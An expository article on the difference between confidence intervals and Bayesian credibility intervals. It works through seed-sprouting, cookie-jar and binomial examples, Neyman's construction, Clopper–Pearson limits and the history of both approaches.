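# Confidence Intervals and Credibility Intervals: Coverage for Every Parameter Value and Average Coverage under a Prior

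## What do the two kinds of interval claim?

An interval estimate is a range of values for an unknown quantity, calculated from data and reported with a percentage. For example, a survey might put a city's average household income between £31,000 and £34,000 "at the 95% level". A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples, whatever the true value is. A 95% credibility interval, also called a credible interval, contains at least 95% of the probability after someone has assigned starting probabilities to the possible values and updated them using the data. The two intervals have the same end points in some problems and very different ones in others. Even when the end points match, the percentages are probabilities of different things.

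### Parameter, observation, procedure

The unknown quantity is the *parameter*, written θ. Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, gave several examples in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), including the average income of the people living permanently in London during 1935. Another is the average lifetime of a radioactive atom, which physicists estimate by counting the particles a sample emits. Each is a fixed but unknown number.

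The *observation*, written x, is what the sample or experiment delivers. A *sampling model* connects the two: it gives the probability f(x|θ) of each possible observation x, for each value the parameter might have. (The vertical bar means "given".)

For example, a gardener plants four seeds from a packet and counts the sprouts. Packets of this variety come in three conditions, in which each seed sprouts with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The parameter θ is the packet's sprouting rate, and x is the number of sprouts, from 0 to 4. If seeds sprout independently, x follows a binomial distribution. Two sprouts out of four can happen in six ways, so the probability of x = 2 is 6 × 0.5² × 0.5² = 0.375 at θ = 0.5 and 6 × 0.2² × 0.8² = 0.1536 at θ = 0.2. The table below shows the whole model, with one extra column on the right.

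| Sprouts (x) | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | Set C(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 0.0625 | 0.0016 | {0.2} |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 0.2500 | 0.0256 | {0.2, 0.5} |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.3750 | 0.1536 | {0.5} |
| 3 | 0.0256 | 0.2500 | 0.4096 | {0.5, 0.8} |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.0625 | 0.4096 | {0.8} |

The extra column is a *procedure*: a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns a set of parameter values to every observation that could occur. The gardener who sees one sprout reports {0.2, 0.5}, and the gardener who sees four reports {0.8}. (With only three possible values the reports are sets, not intervals, but nothing in the definitions depends on that.)

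The procedure is the entire column, and the gardener gets one entry from it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use separate words for the procedure and the interval, because the procedure is a random process and the interval calculated from the data is a fixed object. The same distinction appears in the notation. C(X) is a set that still depends on chance, because capital X is the observation before anyone has made it, while C(x) is the particular set given by the observed value, small x.

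### Coverage

Fix one value of θ and ask how often the procedure will yield a set that contains it. That probability is the procedure's *coverage* at θ:

cov(θ) = P(θ ∈ C(X) | θ)

We find the coverage at a value of θ by going down that value's column in the table and adding the probabilities of the rows whose set includes the value. At θ = 0.2, those are the rows for 0 and 1 sprouts, so the coverage is 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 0.8192. At θ = 0.5, they are the rows for 1, 2 and 3 sprouts, so the coverage is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.875. At θ = 0.8, the coverage is again 0.8192. Coverage is a function of θ, and we don't know which of the three coverages applies to the packet because we don't know its θ.

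A *confidence procedure* gets around this ignorance by having high coverage everywhere. Choose a small number α, the tolerated rate of error. A procedure is a confidence procedure at level 1−α if

cov(θ) ≥ 1−α for every θ.

The gardener's rule qualifies at the 80% level (α = 0.2) because its lowest coverage is about 82%. The set it gives for a particular observation is an 80% confidence interval, or confidence set. The coverage requirement must hold for every θ. A rule that ignored the seeds and always reported {0.8} would have 100% coverage at θ = 0.8 but zero coverage at the other two values, so it would not be a confidence procedure at any level above 0%.

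In his 1937 paper, Neyman required coverage to equal the stated level exactly, whatever the values of θ and any other unknown quantities in the model. Morey and colleagues note that the modern definition requires only that coverage be at least the stated level. This looser requirement is convenient in small discrete problems like the gardener's. With only five possible counts, coverage can change only in jumps, and no assignment of whole rows makes all three columns add up to exactly 80%. Neyman's paper also gives a general method for constructing confidence procedures, which works from the columns of a table like this one.

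### Prior, posterior and credibility

Nothing so far has involved a probability that θ is 0.5. To get one, somebody has to supply probabilities for the parameter values before looking at the observation. These make up the *prior*, p(θ). Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the sampling model to give the *posterior*, which is the probability of each parameter value once the observation is in:

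p(θ|x) = p(θ) f(x|θ) / Σ p(θ′) f(x|θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible values θ′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. When θ can take a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose the gardener drew the packet at random from a merchant's stock, and the merchant's records show that 10% of packets have a sprouting rate of 0.2, 30% a rate of 0.5 and 60% a rate of 0.8. Two of the four seeds sprout.

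| θ | Prior | Probability of two sprouts | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1536 | 0.01536 | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.3750 | 0.11250 | 51.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.1536 | 0.09216 | 41.9% |

The products add up to 0.22002, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Before planting, a good packet was the most probable, at 60%. After two failures out of four, a medium packet is the most probable.

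The *credibility* of a set is its posterior probability:

cred(x) = P(θ ∈ C(x) | x)

After two sprouts, the set {0.5} has a credibility of 51.1%, and {0.5, 0.8} has 51.1 + 41.9 = 93.0%. A *credibility interval* at level 1−α is any set with credibility of at least 1−α, so for this gardener {0.5, 0.8} is an 80% credibility interval and {0.5} is not. The confidence procedure nevertheless gives {0.5} after two sprouts, and its coverage is still at least 82% for every kind of packet.

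However, only the second number depends on the prior. A gardener with no records might give the three rates equal prior weight. After two sprouts, the posterior probabilities are 22.5%, 55.0% and 22.5%. No two rates have a combined probability above 77.5%, so the only 80% credibility interval is the set of all three.

Statisticians have long disagreed about what a prior means. In the seed case it is a frequency, because the gardener drew the packet from a stock of known composition. Neyman accepted Bayes' rule in such cases but thought them exceptional, because parameters are usually constants rather than outcomes of a random draw, and when they are random their probabilities are usually unknown. Under his definition of probability, the chance that the average London income of 1935 lay between £100 and £300 is either zero or one, and one would have to look up the incomes to find out which.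 He contrasted this with Harold Jeffreys's theory, in which previous economic knowledge can justify any probability in between. On Jeffreys's view, a prior may express a state of knowledge about a fixed number, and most uses of credibility intervals rely on a similar interpretation.

### Choosing among credibility intervals

More than one interval can have the same credibility level. For example, the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a distribution contains half of the probability, and so does the range from the 5th to the 55th (Orloff and Bloom 2022, *Probability intervals*, teaching notes for a course at MIT). Statisticians usually choose among such intervals in one of two ways.

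The *equal-tailed* interval leaves the same probability outside at each end, so a 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th percentile to its 97.5th. The *highest-posterior* interval includes parameter values in decreasing order of posterior probability, or posterior density when θ is continuous, until their total probability reaches the stated level. The set {0.5, 0.8} above was built this way, with 0.5 entering first and then 0.8, which brought the total past 80%.

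Aitkin and Liu (2018), in *Confidence, credibility and prediction*, work through an example in which the equal-tailed and highest-posterior intervals differ. An experiment has ten trials, each with the same unknown probability θ of success, and three succeed. The prior for θ is uniform from 0 to 1, so the posterior density is proportional to θ³(1−θ)⁷, which peaks at 0.3 and has a longer tail on the right. Their equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61. Solving numerically for the highest-posterior interval gives about 0.09 to 0.59, with roughly 1.5% of the probability below it and 3.5% above. This interval is slightly shorter (0.495 against 0.500). The choice matters more when the posterior is more skewed. Orloff and Bloom call the equal-tailed interval a good default when the posterior is not too skewed, and note that an interval placed under the highest part of the curve is narrower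 and contains the most likely values.

One can also calculate the credibility of an interval produced by another method. For the same ten trials, a common textbook formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.3 plus or minus two standard errors, or 0.01 to 0.59. Aitkin and Liu find that this interval has a credibility of 96.6% under the uniform prior. The interval alone does not determine its coverage, which also depends on the intervals the formula would give for the other ten possible results.

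### The contrast

A confidence set C(x) contains θ with probability at least 1−α for every fixed value of θ, where the probability is over the data x that θ could produce. A credibility set C(x) contains at least 1−α of the posterior probability of θ, given the x that was observed.

To find coverage in the seed table, we add probabilities down a column, including those for sprout counts the gardener never saw. To find credibility, we use only the row for the count that occurred, weight it by the prior, rescale it to sum to one, and add probabilities along it. A procedure built from credibility intervals is guaranteed to have its stated coverage only on average over that prior.

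### Where the names come from

The credibility interval is the older idea. Thomas Bayes's essay, published in 1763, dealt with the unknown probability of success in repeated trials, as in the example of three successes in ten. Richard Price wrote about half of the published text, including an appendix with all the numerical examples. Stigler's *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* credits him with giving and interpreting the first credible regions there. The history of mathematics site MacTutor, in *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)*, lists a Bayesian interval analysis by Laplace in 1774 and a non-Bayesian one by Lagrange in 1776. According to Aitkin and Liu, nineteenth-century analysts used both approaches without serious conflict, partly because the two gave the same results for the mean of a normal distribution under a uniform prior.

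Neyman introduced the term "confidence interval" in a 1934 paper, where, as quoted by MacTutor, he already allowed the probability of error to be "equal to or less than" the chosen figure. The full theory followed in 1937. In the discussion of the 1934 paper, the statistician Arthur Bowley raised an objection that has been made ever since, wondering whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He argued, in remarks reprinted by Morey and colleagues, that people need to know the chance that the unknown quantity lies within the particular limits obtained, and he did not think the theory led to that.

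Aitkin and Liu explain that statisticians later coined the name "credible interval" to replace "Bayesian confidence interval", which invited confusion. They do not date the change, but MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)* says the word "Bayesian" came into use only around 1950, so the new name is probably no older than that.

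## How does the cookie-jar example show the difference?

In the seed example, the confidence set and the credibility set for two sprouts differed by a single packet type. The two kinds of set differ much more in a cookie puzzle from Keith Winstein's 2010 answer to *What's the difference between a confidence interval and a credible interval?* on Cross Validated, Stack Exchange's statistics site. An earlier version appears in the slides for his lecture *Bayesianness and Frequentism* (2009) under the heading "A Pathological Example", so the numbers are meant to be extreme.

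### One cookie from an unknown jar

A child's mother sometimes orders a jar of chocolate-chip cookies. The delivery company stocks four types of jar, A, B, C and D, and the family never knows which type will arrive. Every jar holds 100 cookies, but the types differ in how many chips the cookies have. The child takes out one cookie at random, counts its chips, and names a set of jar types at the 70% level. The parameter θ is the jar's type, and the observation x is the number of chips in that cookie.

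This is the sampling model, in percentages. Each column adds up to 100.

| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 67 | 1 |

Three of the jars have a typical cookie, with two chips in A, four in C and one in D. Jar B's cookies are spread over all five chip counts, and no count accounts for more than a quarter of them. Jar B causes most of the problems described below for both methods.

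### Working down the columns

The child first builds confidence sets. For each type of jar, he picks chip counts that together account for at least 70% of that jar's cookies, and he includes the jar in the confidence set for each of those counts.

Jar A needs only one count, because 70 of its cookies have two chips. Jar D needs only the one-chip cookies. In jar C the four-chip cookies make up 67%, just short, so he adds the one-chip cookies and reaches 87%. Jar B is expensive. Its three commonest counts add up to 25 + 24 + 20 = 69%, one point too few, so any 70% confidence procedure has to include B after at least four of the five possible counts. He picks one, two, three and four chips, for 88%. (Winstein notes that zero to three would have worked too, at 75%, and that choice would have left no count without a jar.)

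Each row now gives the set of jars for which that chip count was chosen. A cookie with one chip gives {B, C, D}, two chips give {A, B}, three give {B}, and four give {B, C}. Zero chips was not chosen for any jar, so a cookie with no chips gives the empty set.

The coverage is 70% for jar A, 88% for B, 87% for C and 70% for D. Because it is at least 70% for every jar, this is a valid 70% confidence procedure, even though it sometimes gives the empty set.

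### Working along the rows

The child's sister, Bayesia, thinks this is crazy. She wants to know how probable each jar is, given the cookie in his hand, which requires a prior. She assumes that the deliveryman picks each of the four types with equal probability.

Her calculation is easy to follow with 400 deliveries, 100 of each type, in which the cookies come out exactly in proportion. The entries in the table above then become counts. For example, 27 of the 400 deliveries are D jars that yield a chipless cookie, and 28 are A jars that yield a three-chip cookie. In total, 53 deliveries yield a chipless cookie, 110 yield one chip, 95 two, 49 three and 93 four. For the posterior after three chips, she looks only at those 49 deliveries. Of these, 28 were A jars, 20 were B and one was D, so the probabilities are 57.1%, 40.8% and 2.0%. The other rows work the same way.

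| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 22.6% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 17.3% | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 40.8% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 26.9% | 72.0% | 1.1% |

The Bayesian's 70% highest-posterior set is {C, D} if the cookie has zero or one chip, {A} if it has two, {A, B} if it has three and {C} if it has four.

Jar B is never the most probable jar, because for every chip count some other jar yields that count more often. It is in only one credibility set, the one for three chips, because jar A's 57% probability is too low for A to form the set alone.

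### The two results side by side

The next two tables show both sets of answers. Each entry is a count out of the 400 imagined deliveries, and it is bold if the reported set contains the true jar. The bold numbers in a column add up to that jar's coverage, and the bold share of a row's total is that row's credibility.

The confidence sets:

| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D | Set | Credibility |
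|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 27 | empty | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | **19** | **20** | **70** | {B, C, D} | 99% |
| 2 | **70** | **24** | 0 | 1 | {A, B} | 99% |
| 3 | 28 | **20** | 0 | 1 | {B} | 41% |
| 4 | 0 | **25** | **67** | 1 | {B, C} | 99% |
| Coverage | 70% | 88% | 87% | 70% | | |

The credibility sets:

| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D | Set | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
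| 0 | 1 | 12 | **13** | **27** | {C, D} | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | **20** | **70** | {C, D} | 82% |
| 2 | **70** | 24 | 0 | 1 | {A} | 74% |
| 3 | **28** | **20** | 0 | 1 | {A, B} | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | **67** | 1 | {C} | 72% |
| Coverage | 98% | 20% | 100% | 97% | | |

Each method meets its own requirement but falls far short of the other's. Bayesia's sets form only a 20% confidence procedure, because they include the true jar only 20% of the time when it is jar B. Her brother's sets have a credibility level of 0%, because for at least one chip count the set has no chance of containing the true jar.

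If the jars are equally likely, however, the confidence and credibility sets have the same average coverage. It is (70 + 88 + 87 + 70)/4 = 78.75% for the confidence sets and (98 + 20 + 100 + 97)/4 = 78.75% for the credibility sets. Counting along the rows, the confidence sets are right on 0 + 109 + 94 + 20 + 92 = 315 of 400 deliveries, and the credibility sets on 40 + 90 + 70 + 48 + 67 = 315.

For any one procedure, the average taken down the columns must equal the average taken along the rows, because both are computed from the same bold cells. This holds for every model and prior. The two procedures also have the same average as each other here, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. In the 2009 version, jars B and C had different contents, and the averages were 77.25% for the confidence sets and 80.25% for the credibility sets.

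Each method is right on 315 of the 400 deliveries, but not the same 315. Both are right on 247 and both are wrong on 17. On the remaining 136, exactly one method is right, 68 times each. The 68 that only the confidence sets get right are all B jars. The 68 that only the credibility sets get right are 40 chipless cookies from C and D jars and 28 three-chip cookies from A jars. Bayesia's method gets these right in exchange for missing most of the B jars.

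The credibility sets are also smaller. If we weight each set's size by how often it comes up, the confidence sets contain (53×0 + 110×3 + 95×2 + 49×1 + 93×2)/400 = 1.89 jars on average, and the credibility sets contain (53×2 + 110×2 + 95×1 + 49×2 + 93×1)/400 = 1.53. Jar B accounts for the difference, because the confidence sets have to include it on 87% of deliveries to maintain its coverage, while the credibility sets include it on 12%.

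### Complaint one: the empty set

Bayesia first objects that her brother reports the empty set for a cookie with no chips. The jar must be one of the four types, so he knows that this report is wrong. She also objects to his "70%" set for a three-chip cookie, because that set is correct only 41% of the time.

The chipless cookie falls outside the region chosen for every jar, so its confidence set is empty. The definition of a confidence procedure allows this because it does not restrict what the set contains when it misses the true jar. In *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals*, a comparison of the two methods for particle physics, Zech explains that an empty interval can occur in this way when the parameter takes only discrete values.

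The three-chip case has a similar cause that is harder to spot. Two-chip cookies alone give jar A its 70% coverage, so the construction doesn't need to include A after three chips. The resulting set {B} leaves out A, even though an A jar yields three-chip cookies more often than a B jar does (28% against 20%). Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, consider this a serious fault because they think a set that summarizes the evidence must never leave out one parameter value while including another under which the data were less probable.

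They also give an example of the opposite problem, a confidence set that contains every parameter value. The example has three possible outcomes and three parameter values, and it uses a construction that Feldman and Cousins published for particle physics in 1998. At a confidence level of 11/12, about 92%, two of the three outcomes give the set of all three values. That set is certain to contain the true value, so attaching 92% to it is as odd as attaching 70% to the empty set. The remaining outcome gives a single value, which has a credibility of 5/6, or 83%, if the three values start out equally probable. The procedure's coverage is still at least 11/12 for every value. Evans and Zheng call a procedure that sometimes returns the whole parameter space "improper" and "absurd".

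The brother doesn't defend the empty set as an answer, but replies that his rule can return it for chipless cookies and still be wrong no more than 30% of the time for any jar. Chipless cookies turn up at most 27% of the time, in a D jar. His 70% describes the rule, so it remains true after he opens the jar.

This is a sound reply to the charge that he broke his promise, but it concedes the rest of the complaint. A person holding a chipless cookie learns nothing from the empty set, even though the table of percentages clearly favors D. The empty set is at least obviously wrong. With the three-chip cookie, {B} looks like a good, precise answer, but it is right only 41% of the time, and he would need to do his sister's calculation, with her prior, to find that out.

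### Complaint two: a hundred robots

The brother then points out that Bayesia's sets include jar B only when the cookie has three chips, so she is wrong 80% of the time when a B jar arrives.

He makes this vivid with robots. Suppose that 100 robots each sample one cookie from the same type of jar and report a credibility set. If the jar is type B, we should expect the following reports:

| Robots | Chips seen | Report | Credibility | Contains B? |
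|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | {C, D} | 75% | no |
| 19 | 1 | {C, D} | 82% | no |
| 24 | 2 | {A} | 74% | no |
| 20 | 3 | {A, B} | 98% | yes |
| 25 | 4 | {C} | 72% | no |

On a type-B day, 80 of the 100 robots are wrong, and each is at least 72% sure of its wrong answer. (The original text has "more than 73%", which a reader corrected in 2014.) Even the 20 that are right think A is more probable than B. The brother is troubled that the mistakes depend on the type of jar and so happen together, which means a majority vote among the robots would be wrong that day. With his confidence sets, 88 robots would include B and the other 12 would report the empty set. His worst days are type-A and type-D days, when 30 robots would be wrong.

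All 25 robots can be 72% sure of C and still be wrong, because the 72% refers to all deliveries that yield a four-chip cookie. Of the 400 deliveries, 93 yield one, and 67 of those come from C jars. A robot that reports {C} after four chips is therefore right 72% of the time over the whole run of deliveries. On type-B days it is always wrong, and it can't tell that it is a type-B day.

Bayesia admits that her sets have poor coverage on B jars, but she replies that these jars arrive only a quarter of the time, that her coverage for the other three types is excellent, and that she never publishes a nonsensical set. On average, she is right as often as her brother, with smaller sets. But her reply relies on the prior in a way that his did not. His error rate is at most 30% for every type of jar, and therefore for any mixture of deliveries. Her poor coverage of B jars is tolerable only if they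 really are no more common than she assumed.

The failure is also this large partly because of the numbers chosen. In the 2009 slides, the credibility sets covered B jars 60% of the time and C jars 66%, both short of 70% but far above 20%. The more extreme figures probably date from November 2012, when, according to Stack Exchange's edit history, Winstein edited the answer with the note "Made example more compelling". The example is still legitimate, since the definition of a credibility interval allows coverage this low, but it doesn't show how low coverage usually is.

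The robots also look worse because each of them works alone. In 2012 a reader asked how the two methods would change if the child could sample more cookies. Suppose that on a type-B day one robot gets a two-chip cookie and another gets a four-chip cookie. The first is 74% sure of A and the second is 72% sure of C, so both are wrong. If they pool their cookies, they can rule out A, which has no four-chip cookies, and C, which has no two-chip cookies. The probability of drawing these two cookies is 24% × 25% = 6% from B and 1% × 1% = 0.01% from D. Under equal priors, the posterior probability of B is therefore 600/601, or 99.8%.

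If the robots pooled all 100 cookies, they would almost never miss a B jar. But pooling helps only if they can share data before anyone acts on the reports. If each robot must act on its own cookie alone, 80 of them will still act wrongly.

### The same argument, turned on its side

Bayesia and her brother each criticize the other's method for its worst case and ignore its average. She fixes the observation at no chips, where his interval is always wrong. He fixes the jar at type B, where hers is wrong 80% of the time. Both answer that the bad case is rare. In the abstract for a 2011 talk, *Statistics and the Non-Conflict between Bayesians and Frequentists*, Winstein wrote that the criticisms of the two kinds of interval "have a tight symmetry" and can be turned into each other. In the tables, this mostly means exchanging rows for columns.

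The symmetry between rows and columns is only partial. The child can see which row he is in, because he is holding the cookie, but he can't see the column. We also need a prior to say how rare a column is, while the sampling model alone limits how rare a row can be.

The 2009 slides include a smaller example of the same disagreement that doesn't involve intervals. Someone has poisoned a king, and the governors of two islands must test everyone for traces of the poison. The test flags every guilty person and 1% of innocent people. The law requires 95% certainty of guilt before jailing anyone.

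One governor takes this to mean that at most 5% of innocent people may go to jail. He jails everyone who tests positive, including 1% of the innocent, so he stays within the limit. The other governor takes it to mean that at most 5% of the people in jail may be innocent. She assumes that 10% of her islanders are guilty. Among 1,000 people, the test would then flag 100 guilty and 9 innocent, so about 8% of those flagged would be innocent. That exceeds 5%, so she jails nobody.

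The two governors have the same test and agree on the arithmetic. The first governor's rule limits errors within a column, as a confidence procedure does, and the second governor's rule limits errors within a row, as credibility does. The cookie-jar example also shows that a method can comfortably meet one of these limits while failing the other as badly as possible.

### Does the deliveryman have to be random?

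The brother also objects that Bayesia assumed the deliveryman chooses among the four types with equal probability, though she has never met him. Unlike the brother's coverage figures, her percentages depend on that guess.

Bayesia talks about the prior as a fact about deliveries, which invites an objection that a commenter called "probabilityislogic" made in February 2011. Winstein had written that, for a Bayesian, the true value is chosen from some probability distribution. The commenter replied with what is essentially Jeffreys's view, that a prior expresses uncertainty about a fixed value. On that view, the jar need not have been chosen at random, and the equal prior probabilities of one quarter mean only that Bayesia knows nothing that favours one type of jar over another.

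Her sets and their credibilities are the same under this reading, but some of her arguments change. She can no longer say that B jars arrive a quarter of the time, because she doesn't claim to know how often they arrive. She can say only that she had no reason to think a B jar more or less likely than any other type. The 78.75% becomes the success rate she expects given what she knows, and nobody could check it by watching the deliveries unless the company sends out the four types equally often. Her brother can no longer accuse her of making up facts about the deliveryman, but he can ask why having no information should mean giving each type a probability of one quarter, since other weights would give other sets.

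The robots' reports don't change with how Bayesia interprets her prior. We calculated them with the jar fixed at type B, so they depend on the percentages in column B and the sets she chose.

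## What does a confidence interval guarantee, and how is one built?

In the cookie puzzle, the brother picked enough chip counts for each jar to account for 70% of its cookies, then read his confidence sets off the rows. This is Neyman's general method, and it works for any sampling model, including those with infinitely many parameter values and possible observations.

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman asks for a rule that, before sampling, has a chosen probability of giving limits that enclose the parameter θ, whatever θ is. He first considers a more natural requirement, that once the data are in, θ has, say, a 99% probability of lying between the calculated limits. He drops this requirement because his definition of probability rules it out for a constant such as the average London income.

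### The construction and its proof

1. For every possible value of θ, choose a set of observations A(θ) that has a total probability of at least 1−α under that value. This set is the *acceptance region* of θ.
2. Observe x.
3. Report C(x), the set of all values of θ whose acceptance regions contain x.

The proof that this gives a confidence procedure takes two lines:

θ ∈ C(X) exactly when X ∈ A(θ), by step 3.

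So cov(θ) = P(θ ∈ C(X) | θ) = P(X ∈ A(θ) | θ) ≥ 1−α for every θ, by step 1.

The proof assigns no probabilities to θ. It considers one value of θ at a time and uses only probabilities from the sampling model.

This method can produce any confidence procedure. For each θ, we can collect the observations for which the procedure includes θ. Together, these observations have probability at least 1−α under θ, so they form an acceptance region, and applying step 3 to these regions recovers the original procedure.

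Each acceptance region A(θ) also defines a statistical test, which rejects the hypothesis that the parameter equals θ when the observation falls outside A(θ). If the hypothesis is true, the test rejects it with probability at most α. The confidence set consists of all values of θ that these tests do not reject.

Step 1 leaves a lot of freedom, and Neyman restricted it more than later statisticians do. He required the reported values to form an unbroken interval and every possible observation to lie in at least one acceptance region, which rules out empty sets. In the same paper he discards an otherwise reasonable-looking choice of regions because some observations would fall in none of them. The brother's rule would also have failed this condition, because it gives the empty set after a chipless cookie.

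### A normal mean

Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity θ 25 times. The measurements vary around θ according to a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 10, so their average has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2. The average lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ with 95% probability, so we can let the acceptance region of each θ run from θ − 3.92 to θ + 3.92. The observed average is 103.

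| θ | Acceptance region | Contains 103? |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 94.08 to 101.92 | no |
| 100 | 96.08 to 103.92 | yes |
| 106 | 102.08 to 109.92 | yes |
| 108 | 104.08 to 111.92 | no |

The values that pass this check run from 99.08 to 106.92. In general, x is within 1.96 standard errors of θ exactly when θ is within 1.96 standard errors of x, so the 95% confidence interval is x ± 1.96 standard errors. Its coverage is exactly 95% for every θ.

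Other acceptance regions give other intervals. If the acceptance region for θ contains every average above θ − 1.645 standard errors, its probability is again 95%, but the interval has only an upper limit, 103 + 3.29 = 106.29. Neyman thought many practical problems call for a one-sided limit. A buyer of seed wants to know the lowest plausible germination rate, and a buyer of manufactured goods the highest plausible share of defects.

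### A proportion: the Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934) gives confidence limits for a proportion, with charts for reading them off. Its acceptance regions are equal-tailed. For each θ, we leave out as many of the lowest counts as we can while keeping their combined probability below α/2, then do the same with the highest counts.

Suppose ten trials give no successes and we want a 95% interval for the probability of success, θ. A count of zero is in the acceptance region of θ if its probability, (1−θ)¹⁰, is at least 0.025. This probability is 0.028 at θ = 0.30 and 0.021 at θ = 0.32, so the interval includes 0.30 but not 0.32. The boundary is where (1−θ)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives θ = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.3085. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.31.

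The same calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) when there are no successes in n trials, a formula that appears in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013). With 100 trials the limit falls to 0.036. For most other counts, software has to solve the equations numerically. Three successes in ten give an interval of 0.07 to 0.65, wider than the credibility interval of 0.11 to 0.61 from a uniform prior.

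The textbook formula for a proportion, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in these small samples. After no successes in ten trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives the single value 0. In *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a guide to testing devices such as radiation detectors, Lu (2020) considers a device that succeeds in 17 of 20 tests. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.62 to 0.97, while the textbook formula gives 0.69 to 1.01, which includes impossible probabilities above 1.

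### Why counts push coverage above the stated level

In the normal example we could put the ends of the acceptance region anywhere, so we could make its probability exactly 95%. With counts, coverage changes only in jumps, as in the seed table.

With ten trials and θ = 0.5, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures is equally likely, so every probability is a multiple of 1/1,024. Since 5% of 1,024 is 51.2, no set of counts has a probability of exactly 95%, and a region that must contain at least 95% has to contain more. The Clopper–Pearson region leaves out 0 and 1, whose combined probability is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. It can't also leave out 2, because that would bring the lower tail to 5.5%, above the 2.5% allowed. By symmetry it leaves out 9 and 10, so the region runs from 2 to 8 and the coverage is 97.9%. At θ = 0.1 the region is 0 to 3, and the coverage is 98.7%.

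Splitting the error equally between the tails adds to the excess coverage, but no other split removes it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that only a randomized procedure can have exactly the stated coverage for every parameter value. For example, a statistician could use a random number to decide whether a borderline count belongs to the region. Two people with the same data could then report different intervals, which few users would accept.

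The excess coverage makes the interval wider. Thulin shows that the average width of a Clopper–Pearson interval is roughly the width given by the normal approximation plus 1/n. For a 95% interval with an average width of 0.05 when the proportion is about 5%, the normal approximation gives a sample size of 292, and Thulin's figure for the Clopper–Pearson interval is 329. Some narrower intervals keep the guarantee but have odd properties. With the shortest of them, the 90% interval is not always inside the 95% one.

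Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not insist on the full guarantee, and recommend approximate intervals whose coverage is sometimes a little below the stated level. But the textbook formula, which is also an approximation, can fall far below it. They report that when θ = 0.005, the coverage of its 95% interval is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. Thulin notes that some regulators require an interval that keeps the guarantee.

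### What "for every value" buys

The brother's 30% limit on errors held for any mixture of deliveries. Similarly, a confidence procedure's average coverage is at least 1−α under every prior, even one chosen to make the average as low as possible. This is because the average is Σ p(θ) cov(θ), each cov(θ) is at least 1−α, and the prior probabilities add up to one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman method of confidence intervals* also notes that the method remains valid if θ is random, whatever its distribution.

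In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Neyman recalls that he began as a "quasi-Bayesian". He assumed that θ had an unknown prior distribution and looked for intervals that would cover θ with the same probability under any prior. Churchill Eisenhart, who attended his lectures in London, remarked that the theory would look nicer if it left out priors from the start. Neyman followed this advice in his 1937 paper.

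The second benefit is that the guarantee applies across a series of different problems. Suppose a statistician deals with a thousand problems over the years, each with its own parameter, true value and sampling model. If every interval comes from a 99% procedure, about 99% of them will contain the true value. Neyman therefore did not need to assume that the same experiment is repeated many times. People often explain the 95% that way, which sounds irrelevant to a scientist who will do the experiment once.

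Neyman suggested an experiment with random numbers for readers who wanted to check this. Two numbers are drawn from a range between 0 and an unknown θ, with all values equally likely. The statistician reports that θ is between the larger number and twice the larger number. This is wrong only if both numbers fall in the lower half of the range, which has a probability of ¼, so the coverage is 75% for every θ. Neyman then listed 400 problems with an arbitrary mixture of true values: θ is 1 in 155 of them, 30 in 190, and 2, 10 or 20 in the rest. He predicted that the share of correct intervals would be close to 75%, and that a share outside 69% to 81%, almost three standard errors on either side, would be extremely surprising. Readers could change the mixture as they liked.

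The prediction assumes that the 400 problems are independent. If a laboratory uses the same faulty scale in all of them, its intervals could all miss the true values.

### Stating and being wrong

Neyman told practising statisticians to do the experiment, calculate the limits, and state that θ lies between them. Following these instructions is a random experiment that ends in a true or false statement. At level 1−α, the statement is false with probability at most α, which is the only justification for making it. A statistician who makes such statements throughout a career will be wrong in at most about a fraction α of them.

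On this reading, the 95% is how often a habit leads to true statements, not how strongly the statistician should believe any one of them. Neyman called this habit "inductive behavior" and contrasted it with the "inductive reasoning" of Ronald Fisher, who wanted statistics to measure how strongly data support a hypothesis. In the 1977 article, Neyman tells the user to "assert (or act on the assumption)" that θ lies within the limits.

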